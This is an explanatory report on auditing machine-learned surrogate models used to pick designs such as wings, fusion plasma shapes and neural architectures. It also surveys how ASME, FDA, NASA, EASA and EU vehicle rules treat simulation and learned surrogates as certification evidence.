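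| Rounds without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Core-hours for wings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 300 |
| 59 | 5% | 1,800 |
| 299 | 1% | 9,100 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 91,000 |

Testing random designs would take far more runs than the audit to give the same assurance. If the surrogate badly over-rates a fraction p of random candidates, a pool of N contains at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, and in the worst case the surrogate always picks it. With p = 1% and N = 100, this probability is 63%. For pools of this size, guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 1% among the picks would require showing that p is at most about 0.01%, which takes about 30,000 random evaluations. The audit takes a hundredth as many because it measures the failure rate among the picks directly.

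A surrogate can pass the audit and still pick poor designs. For example, one that gave every design a very low score would pass because it would never over-rate anything. To get a guarantee about quality, engineers can use the picks' true values to set a floor. They run 120 rounds, sort these values from worst to best and take the 12th as the floor. With 95% confidence, at most 20% of later picks will fall below it.

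Showing that the picks are close to the best designs available takes far more evaluations, because it requires evidence about designs the surrogate rejected. In each round of this audit, engineers evaluate the pick and one new random candidate, and record whether the candidate is clearly better. For pools of 100 and a failure rate of 10%, this takes at least 5,990 evaluations. Ma and Zhao prove that no other audit can do much better in the worst case. If one excellent kind of design is among thousands of kinds that the surrogate scores poorly, the scores don't show which kind it is, so an auditor has to try them one after another.

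A sound surrogate can also fail this audit. On one artificial problem with several nearly equal peaks, the audit couldn't have given a limit below about 73% even for a surrogate with perfect predictions, because new random candidates often beat the best of an earlier pool.

### Results on tasks with known answers

Ma and Zhao tested the framework on 1,152 settings of one machine-learning program, 576 settings of another and 15,625 neural-network architectures from a public benchmark. They knew the true score of every candidate, so they could compare each audit with the exact failure rate. They have released software for running audits, but hadn't yet released the experiment code and data when the paper appeared.

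Two linear surrogates trained by the same recipe over-rated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates, so a conventional test would treat them as equals. When they picked from pools of 1,000, however, the first never over-rated its pick and the second always did. Over-rating poor candidates does no harm if their inflated scores still fall short of the top. A more cautious surrogate over-rated 4.8% of random candidates and none of its picks, so a test on random candidates would have rejected a surrogate that was safe to use.

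Conformal floors had a similar problem. A design's true value should fall below its conformal floor at most 20% of the time. On random candidates, the floors failed 12% to 23% of the time, roughly within that limit. On designs the surrogates picked from pools of 100, they failed 0% to 99% of the time across 16 surrogates. Floors from an audit with the same 120 evaluations failed 4% to 15% of the time. In the six cases where the conformal floors held, the audit's floors were higher on average, and so more useful.

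Ma and Zhao also compared 432 surrogates to see which measure best predicted how much value a surrogate's picks would lose. The rank correlation with that loss was 0.89 to 0.99 for the audit measure, or 0.80 to 0.94 when they limited the audit to 120 rounds, and 0.33 to 0.80 for R². As they acknowledge, the audit had an advantage, since it measures nearly the same thing as the outcome it predicts. The result for R² is more informative, because R² predicted the loss fairly well on two tasks but poorly on the third, and a team that knows only R² can't tell which kind of task it has.

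Random search needs 100 evaluations on average to find a neural network in the top 1%. About a quarter of the networks the surrogate picked from pools of 100 were in the top 1%, so finding one took about four evaluations, or 25 times fewer. Training the surrogate took another 200 evaluations and auditing it took 120. With those included, finding 100 top-1% networks takes 14 times fewer evaluations than random search, and finding 25 takes six times fewer. The total number of evaluations falls below that of random search after about four such networks.

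Random search is a weak baseline, though, as Ma and Zhao acknowledge, and a good conventional optimizer would narrow the gap. The audit tells engineers in advance what quality of picks to expect. It doesn't add to the saving, because they still evaluate every pick before certifying it.

Certifying the best item on a fixed list requires separate evidence for every item, and a great deal of it for near-ties. On the list of 1,152 settings, it took an average of 480,555 noisy evaluations to certify that a choice was within 5% of the full range of scores from the best, compared with 340 for an uncertified recommendation.

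If a surrogate fails the audit, the best repair is to evaluate the designs it rates highest and correct those predictions first. On artificial problems, this restored a lost guarantee after 50 to 530 corrections, while correcting random predictions did not restore it within 6,400. Concentrating on designs with high predicted scores works less well during the original training. On the hardest problem, it took three times as many evaluations as even sampling to reach the same guarantee, because the surrogate also has to learn which competing regions are bad.

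### Why a licence lapses

Ma and Zhao call a passed audit a licence, which lapses when anything in step 1 changes. Retraining gives a surrogate new errors, and the same recipe can produce both a safe surrogate and a dangerous one, as the two linear surrogates show. The surrogate's own predictions can't renew the licence, for the same reason that they couldn't certify a wing.

A change in the candidates can be just as serious. Suppose 1% of the candidates sent to an audited surrogate are now a new type of design that it greatly overrates. A pool of 100 will contain at least one of these designs 63% of the time, and the surrogate will pick it. In general, the failure rate for a pool of N candidates can rise by up to N × β, where β is the total variation distance between the old and new mixes of candidates.

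Licences lasted much longer than this in the experiments. Ma and Zhao added more and more weak architectures to the pools, and the failure rate first exceeded the promised 20% at a β of about 0.2. A new audit with 120 evaluations restored the guarantee in all 48 cases. But this was an easy test, because a surrogate rarely picks weak candidates from a large pool. An AI designer trained on the surrogate's scores would cause worse drift, towards designs the surrogate over-rates.

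A licence also lapses if the goal changes, for example when a team reuses a surrogate for a different cruise speed. In the corresponding experiment, Ma and Zhao judged the same architectures by their accuracy on two other image collections. All 24 renewed licences held, again with 120 evaluations each.

Renewal may take more work if the surrogate must first be trained on the new designs. *A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates* (2026) studied surrogates for the steep pressure drop at the edge of a fusion plasma. After a mild shift to a new family of plasma shapes, about 30 simulations were enough to make the error bars reliable again. Using the surrogates' own uncertainty to choose the simulations helped little at first, reducing the number needed to close half of the accuracy gap from 119 to 107.

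*When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (Zhang, 2026) tested surrogates on real measurements of tiny droplets and fat-like particles made in microfluidic devices, which push fluids through very narrow channels. Zhang withheld whole groups of measurements and treated each group as a new laboratory task. With at most 20 measurements from the new group, surrogates came within 25% of their original error in 94% of the cases with new chemistry and 90% of those from a new laboratory, but only 40% of those with a new device. On a stricter reading of the rules, the figure for new chemistry falls to 27%. Both studies measured accuracy or error bars on ordinary designs, so a team would still have to audit the designs its surrogate selects.

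### Shortcuts and rival methods

Ma and Zhao tested whether dangerous surrogates could be identified without new evaluations. They applied measures such as the distance between the highest-rated candidates and the training data to 120 surrogates. For linear surrogates, the best measures separated dangerous from safe ones almost perfectly. For surrogates built from decision trees, the best measures did no better than guessing, though only seven of those surrogates were dangerous. Zhang also found no statistic that could certify individual candidates without new measurements. Intervals meant to contain 90% of results contained 91% in internal tests but only 55% in cases from outside publications.

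Nobody seems to have published a reply to Ma and Zhao yet, but there are several alternatives to their audit. In *Confidence on the Focal* (2024), Jin and Ren build a conformal interval using only the errors on calibration designs that would have been selected in the new design's place. Ma and Zhao consider this method sharper where its assumptions hold. It can reuse old test data if the new candidates come from the same source. But when a surrogate picks one design from a pool of 100, only about one random calibration design in 100 would have taken its place. Finding the nine designs needed for a 90% interval would therefore take about 900 calibration runs.

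For a shortlist, conformal selection may suit engineers better, because it tests whether each candidate meets a requirement and limits the expected share of false picks on the list. *Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power* (2025) is part of this line of work. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) handles cases that arrive one at a time, as they would from an AI agent. Among the selected cases, it keeps the error rate close to the target, while ordinary conformal sets are wrong far too often.

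A team that retrains its surrogate could adapt a test from *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026), which deals with updates to language models where developers try several new versions and keep the best. The test counts the questions that the chosen version newly gets right and those it newly gets wrong, and it stays exact despite this selection. A similar test could show that a new surrogate is better than the old one, but not that it is good enough.

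### From software settings to physical designs

All of Ma and Zhao's experiments used machine-learning tasks or artificial problems. The proofs don't depend on the subject, so the audit's arithmetic also applies to surrogates that simulate wings and crashes, but the measured savings and the slow decay of licences may not carry over.

Stellarators, fusion devices that hold a hot plasma in a twisted magnetic field, provide a physical example. The shape of the plasma determines how well they work. In *CHORD*, Cadena and Merlo (2026) describe a surrogate from the company Proxima Fusion that correctly classified 96.8% of 509,000 held-out shapes as meeting the requirements or not. They ran the same type of optimizer against it in two ways and checked 50 picks from each with the solver. When the optimizer varied the 81 numbers that define a shape, none of the 50 passed, because the solver didn't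 converge on them. When it varied 16 numbers that another network turns into shapes resembling known good ones, all 50 passed.

The failed picks lay 27.6 units from the nearest training shape, compared with about 1.2 for the successful ones. Yet the surrogate gave the failed picks better scores than any of the roughly one million acceptable shapes in the dataset had achieved. A licence therefore has to name the search as well as the surrogate, and state how the team counts failed solver runs. If the auditors had dropped those runs, they would have had no results for the first search and would have judged some WingBench searches on only a quarter of the picks.

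The 50 successes out of 50 all came from one search and were nearly identical, so they amount to little more than one round of an audit. A proper audit would repeat the whole search from independent random starts and run the solver on one selected design from each. A solver run takes about 50 processor-seconds here, so 299 rounds would take about four hours on one processor, plus the time for the searches. If the search uses solver feedback, every round must include those runs too. With WingBench's 32 CFD evaluations per search, 299 rounds would take about 290,000 core-hours.

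An audit can also cover model discrepancy, but only if the reference evaluation is a physical test, which is feasible for small things that laboratories can make in large numbers. Anthropic's protein experiment was close to such an audit, and 21 of its 43 top-ranked designs bound their targets. If those designs count as independent rounds, the true success rate is probably between a third and two-thirds.

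Running 300 physical car crash tests would cost $9 million at Toyota's figure of $30,000 each, and someone would have to build a different car design for every round. An audit of this kind is impossible for aircraft and reactors. The T-7A programme's seven prototypes and test aircraft were all attempts at the same design. Even seven successes with seven independent designs would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 35%.

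Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* describes a similar limit in a field where experiments are plentiful. An A/B test shows two versions of something, such as a headline, to different groups of users. Language models' predictions recovered the true effects in data from thousands of past tests, but only with certain calibration methods. Nobody can verify beforehand that those methods will work for a new kind of change, and they are less likely to work the more it differs from earlier ones.

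A team that plans to build only one wing has little use for an audit, even if it can run the solver enough times to do one. It would do better to run CFD on its 300 most promising candidates, which would give it a solver result for the wing it chooses. An audit is useful when an AI system or a design office will use the same surrogate for thousands of choices and can't run the solver on all of them. Even then, a 1% failure rate means about ten over-rated designs in every thousand, which is excellent for screening but far too many for accepting aircraft.

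## What regulators and standards bodies accept from simulation

Regulators accept simulation results as evidence for medical devices, aircraft and vehicles, usually alongside physical tests. They want more proof that a model is sound when a decision relies on it more heavily or when a wrong decision would have worse consequences. By that standard, using a learned surrogate to screen designs is fairly easy to justify. No authority is publicly known to have accepted one as the main evidence for a new design.

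### Evidence in proportion to risk

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) set out this approach for medical devices in its standard V&V 40, *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018). A company first writes down the question it has to answer, such as whether a stent will survive ten years of heartbeats, and what the model will contribute to the answer. It then rates the model's influence, meaning how much of the evidence comes from the model, and the consequence of a wrong decision. These two ratings determine the model risk. The company sets stricter goals for verification, validation and uncertainty estimates when the risk is higher, then checks whether the model meets them.

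The same model can therefore be low-risk in one use and high-risk in another. A later physical test doesn't always make the model's influence small. ASME (2026) published a worked example about the tibial tray of a knee implant, the plate that sits on top of the shinbone. Trays come in several sizes, and the model identifies the worst-case size for fatigue testing. If it picks the wrong one, the laboratory tests a stronger tray and the weakest goes on sale untested.

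The 2018 edition of V&V 40 is still current, and ASME limits its scope to physics-based models. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends the standard to manufacturers in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). According to Lenz (2022), in an article of the same title, FDA complained in the 2021 draft that companies often gave no clear rationale for trusting their models. Like V&V 40, the final guidance doesn't cover standalone machine-learning models (MedTech Intelligence, *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*), so a surrogate that replaced the physics model altogether would probably fall outside it. In January 2025 FDA proposed a similar risk-based framework for AI models, but only for evidence about drugs and biological products.

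### NASA's rules for surrogates

NASA's rules for simulations explicitly include surrogates. The current rules are in the *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), known as 7009B. Programmes have to follow the standard only if a directive cites it, though NASA strongly recommends it for critical decisions. In a handbook on the standard, NASA (2026) explains that it needs such rules more than most because a spacecraft is often one of a kind and may never fly a test mission, whereas an airliner's maker can correct its predictions over many hours of test flights.

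The handbook lists 11 factors for assessing credibility. Five concern how engineers developed the model, including where its data came from, and six concern how they use it, including whether they built it for the proposed use. A machine-learned surrogate used for a critical decision has to go through the same credibility and risk evaluations as any other model.

For AI models, NASA recommends evidence that the training data were sufficient to fit every parameter, included abnormal conditions, and were checked for coincidental patterns. It also warns that training data that are "too clean" can leave a model unable to handle noisy real inputs. Solver results contain very little noise, so this warning matters for any surrogate trained on them that will receive measurements.

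A team that downloads a pretrained surrogate may be unable to get some of this evidence. NASA notes that "open" AI models often come with their weights but not their training data, which can make them difficult or impossible to evaluate. A carmaker that adapts Crashtral would need Mistral's simulations, or a detailed account of them, to meet the same standard.

### ASME's work on machine learning

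ASME has a subcommittee on machine learning, VVUQ 70, but its framework is still a proposal. Its chair, Joshua Kaizer of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes one version in *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*. This version covers only models that predict physical values. Kaizer starts from a set of axioms that must hold if a model is credible, then assesses whether the developers can reasonably demonstrate each one. Existing frameworks are mostly based on experience of past mistakes, so Kaizer thinks they may be poor at finding new kinds of error.

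The proposal treats a physics-based model as a special case of a data-driven one, in which engineers know more than they could learn from the data alone. A solver's equations give engineers a reason to expect sensible results between and beyond the measured cases. They have much less reason to expect this from a network trained on the solver's output, unless they check its predictions against the equations.

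Kaizer also points out that engineers have used data-driven models for over a century, and that regulators have accepted some of them for important decisions. In US reactor licensing, fuel companies fit formulas to experiments on heated rods to predict when boiling water will stop cooling the fuel properly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission approves these formulas for the tested range, with a safety margin. Regulators evidently don't object to a model just because it is fitted to data. But these formulas are based on physical measurements of similar fuel, and a new fuel design usually needs new experiments, whereas most surrogates for wings and crashes are trained only on solver output.

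Others have begun to apply credibility assessments to surrogates. *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-based Surrogate Model Prediction on NACA 0012 Airfoil* (Kirsch, Fathi and Rider, 2024) assesses a surrogate's predictions of the flow around a standard airfoil. But Jakeman and colleagues say that good practice has lagged behind the use of machine learning in science.

### Certification by analysis

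In aviation, "certification by analysis" means using calculations in place of some of the tests that show an aircraft meets the rules. *Development Strategies for Uncertainty Quantification to Enable Aircraft Certification by Analysis*, a NASA paper, states that the calculation must be accurate enough to provide the same level of safety as a flight test would. NASA commissioned *A guide for aircraft certification by analysis* (Mauery, 2021) on how to meet this condition. Juan Alonso, who co-wrote the guide, told Aerospace America that for many of the required scenarios, predictions aren't accurate enough to replace flight tests and nobody knows their margin of error.

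Progress since then has been slow. Aviation Daily's *DLR Sees Certification By Analysis Helping To Mature Technology Sooner* (2026) still describes certification by analysis as a long-pursued idea that has not yet been realized. Two documents meant to support the change, AIAA's *When Flight Modelling Is Used to Reduce Flight Testing Supporting Aircraft Certification* (2021) and a draft European standard, *Verification and validation of numerical models and simulations* (2025), present their methods as preparation for possible future uses.

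Authorities accept a mixture of calculation and testing. Elena Garcia, a structures expert at the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes how this works for flutter in *Aeroelastic certification with EASA* (2026). The applicant calculates how the structure, the air and the flight controls interact, and supports the result with wind-tunnel tests, flight tests and ground tests that shake the aircraft to find its natural frequencies. For light aircraft, EASA may accept calculation alone for a modification or a restricted range of flight conditions. But Garcia says that flight testing alone is normally not reliable enough.

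EASA drafted more general advice on structural simulation for large aircraft in *Modelling & Simulation* (2020). It wants applicants to document verification, validation, errors and uncertainties, any extrapolation beyond the validation domain, the skills of the staff, and their records. The hardest question is usually whether a new design is similar enough to one the company has already tested. If an approved aircraft becomes somewhat heavier, the old model may be enough, perhaps with a few extra tests. A new kind of structure needs new validation, and many small changes can add up to a large one.

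The draft also suggests that if the calculated strain exceeds a threshold, for example 80% of the maximum allowed, the company could run a test to increase confidence in the calculation. The draft is not binding, and EASA was still reviewing comments on it in December 2025, according to the agency's *Overview of planned, under development, and final Certification Memoranda*.

The US position is similar where the rules are specific. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has guidance, last revised in 2018, on certifying aircraft seats by analysis. EASA cites it as a guide to which seat changes a validated calculation can cover and which need another test.

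### What EASA has said about learned surrogates

Most aviation guidance on AI covers systems that help operate aircraft or manage traffic, not models that provide evidence about a design. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025) compares the FAA's and EASA's frameworks for machine learning in aircraft systems. EASA (2026) has since released the last planned issue of its AI concept paper for comment, extending the guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations with no human present.

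A more relevant short paper, which EASA (2026) presented to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September, discusses AI tools that approved organisations use in their work. A tool may not need qualification (formal evidence that it is fit for its purpose) if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without this verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. A surrogate used only to choose which wings to send to the solver would probably meet the condition for going without qualification, but one whose drag or stress figures go straight into a certification report would not.

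EASA has also commissioned such a surrogate. The Swiss university ZHAW trained networks to predict the aerodynamic forces on a drone with rotors and wings, then connected them to conventional flight and structural programs. At the final event, recorded in EASA's *MODEL-SI* (2024), the team reported an average error of about 3% for the network that combined several levels of simulation. The team also said that reliability needed to improve before anyone used such models in certification, and that errors were hard to investigate and catch. It suggested using more than one method as a remedy.

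In 2026 Garcia still listed AI surrogates under future developments. None of these standards, guides and presentations records an authority accepting a learned surrogate as the main evidence for a new design. Certification files are mostly confidential, so an unpublicised case is possible, but it would be surprising because the agencies are still working out what evidence they would want.

### Virtual tests for vehicles

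The EU's 2018 framework regulation on vehicle approval lets manufacturers replace physical tests with simulation for a fixed list of requirements. Most concern geometry or fairly simple strength, such as the driver's field of view, sharp projections on the bodywork and the guards that keep cars from sliding under trucks. The manufacturer must first run a physical test and show that its model gives comparable results. It must report later changes to the model or software that could invalidate the comparison, and the authority may then require a new comparison.

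Bus makers can also simulate a rollover to show that the body would leave passengers enough space to survive. Full-scale frontal and side impacts of cars aren't on the list, so carmakers still have to crash real cars. Euro NCAP, which rates cars for buyers but doesn't approve them, does use manufacturers' simulations of some impacts and checks them with physical sled tests.

These rules predate surrogates like Crashtral. Even if an authority accepted one, the duty to report changes would be awkward for an owner who regularly retrains the model, since each version could need its own comparison with a physical test.

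### One surrogate in two roles

Suppose an aircraft company has a surrogate that predicts the peak strain in metal brackets. For 90% of the brackets held back from training, its prediction is within 10% of the solver's. The company considers two uses for it:

| | Screening brackets | Replacing a structural test |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which 50 of 5,000 proposed brackets should the solver analyse? | Will this bracket, which holds part of the flight controls, carry the required load? |
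| Influence of the surrogate | Low, because the solver and a load test follow | High, because no later check would reveal an error |
| Consequence of an error | A wasted solver run or a lost good design | Possible loss of control in flight |
| Reasonable evidence | Accuracy on held-back brackets, and solver runs on a few rejected ones | Solver results for this bracket, load tests on brackets with the same features, and a proven error limit for brackets that a search selected |

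The existing evidence is nearly enough for screening. In the second role, a surrogate might predict a strain of 78% of the maximum allowed. This is below EASA's example threshold of 80%, so the company might conclude that it needs no test. But if the solver's strain is 10% higher than the surrogate's, it is 86% of the maximum, and if the real strain is another 15% higher than the solver's, it reaches 99%. One bracket in ten has a surrogate error larger than 10%, and the share may be higher among brackets that an optimizer picked for their low predicted strain.

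Replacing the test with the surrogate would also save the company less than using the surrogate for screening, which avoids 4,950 solver runs. The test only requires loading one small piece of metal until it breaks. Replacing a test of a whole wing would save far more, but the company would have few earlier wing tests to support the surrogate's predictions.

### Whether authorities should accept more

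Advocates of wider acceptance for surrogates can point out that the accepted methods are also approximate. According to Garcia, full Navier–Stokes simulations take too much computation, so the standard aerodynamic model for flutter is the doublet-lattice method, a simplified calculation that engineers correct for effects such as viscosity. A surrogate trained on Navier–Stokes simulations might be just as fast and more accurate near the speed of sound.

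Authorities also rely on calculation where testing is too dangerous. A large aircraft must be free of flutter at up to 1.15 times its design dive speed, but test pilots don't fly beyond the dive speed, so the evidence for that margin comes from analysis. Requiring a physical test for everything also has drawbacks. According to an abstract for an EASA conference session on composite structures, the reliance on testing has produced acceptable safety, but development costs and times have risen significantly. These delays also reduce safety if they keep safer designs out of service.

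Engineers have compared the doublet-lattice method with real aircraft for decades and know where it goes wrong. A new surrogate has no such record, and retraining it can change its errors. Better training data may not exist either. In the MODEL-SI project, full simulations with turning rotors took so much computation that the team couldn't build a database from them in 20 months.

Approval would also give companies a reason to search for designs that the approved surrogate predicts are safe, and that search would tend to favor designs for which the prediction is wrong. Record-keeping is another obstacle, because EASA expects companies to be able to reproduce their analyses for as long as a design is in service, which can be decades for an aircraft. For a surrogate, that means keeping the weights, the training data and software that can still run the model.

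The objections are strong for new designs but much weaker for small changes to designs a company has already tested, where authorities sometimes accept calculation alone. A surrogate could also help engineers choose which conditions to run in the solver and give to the test pilots. In MODEL-SI, software that grouped the simulated flights found that structural loads rose at one drone mass, probably because of a resonance. Engineers can confirm a finding like that with a conventional calculation and a test. They would still need to choose some other conditions themselves, in case the surrogate has missed a dangerous one.
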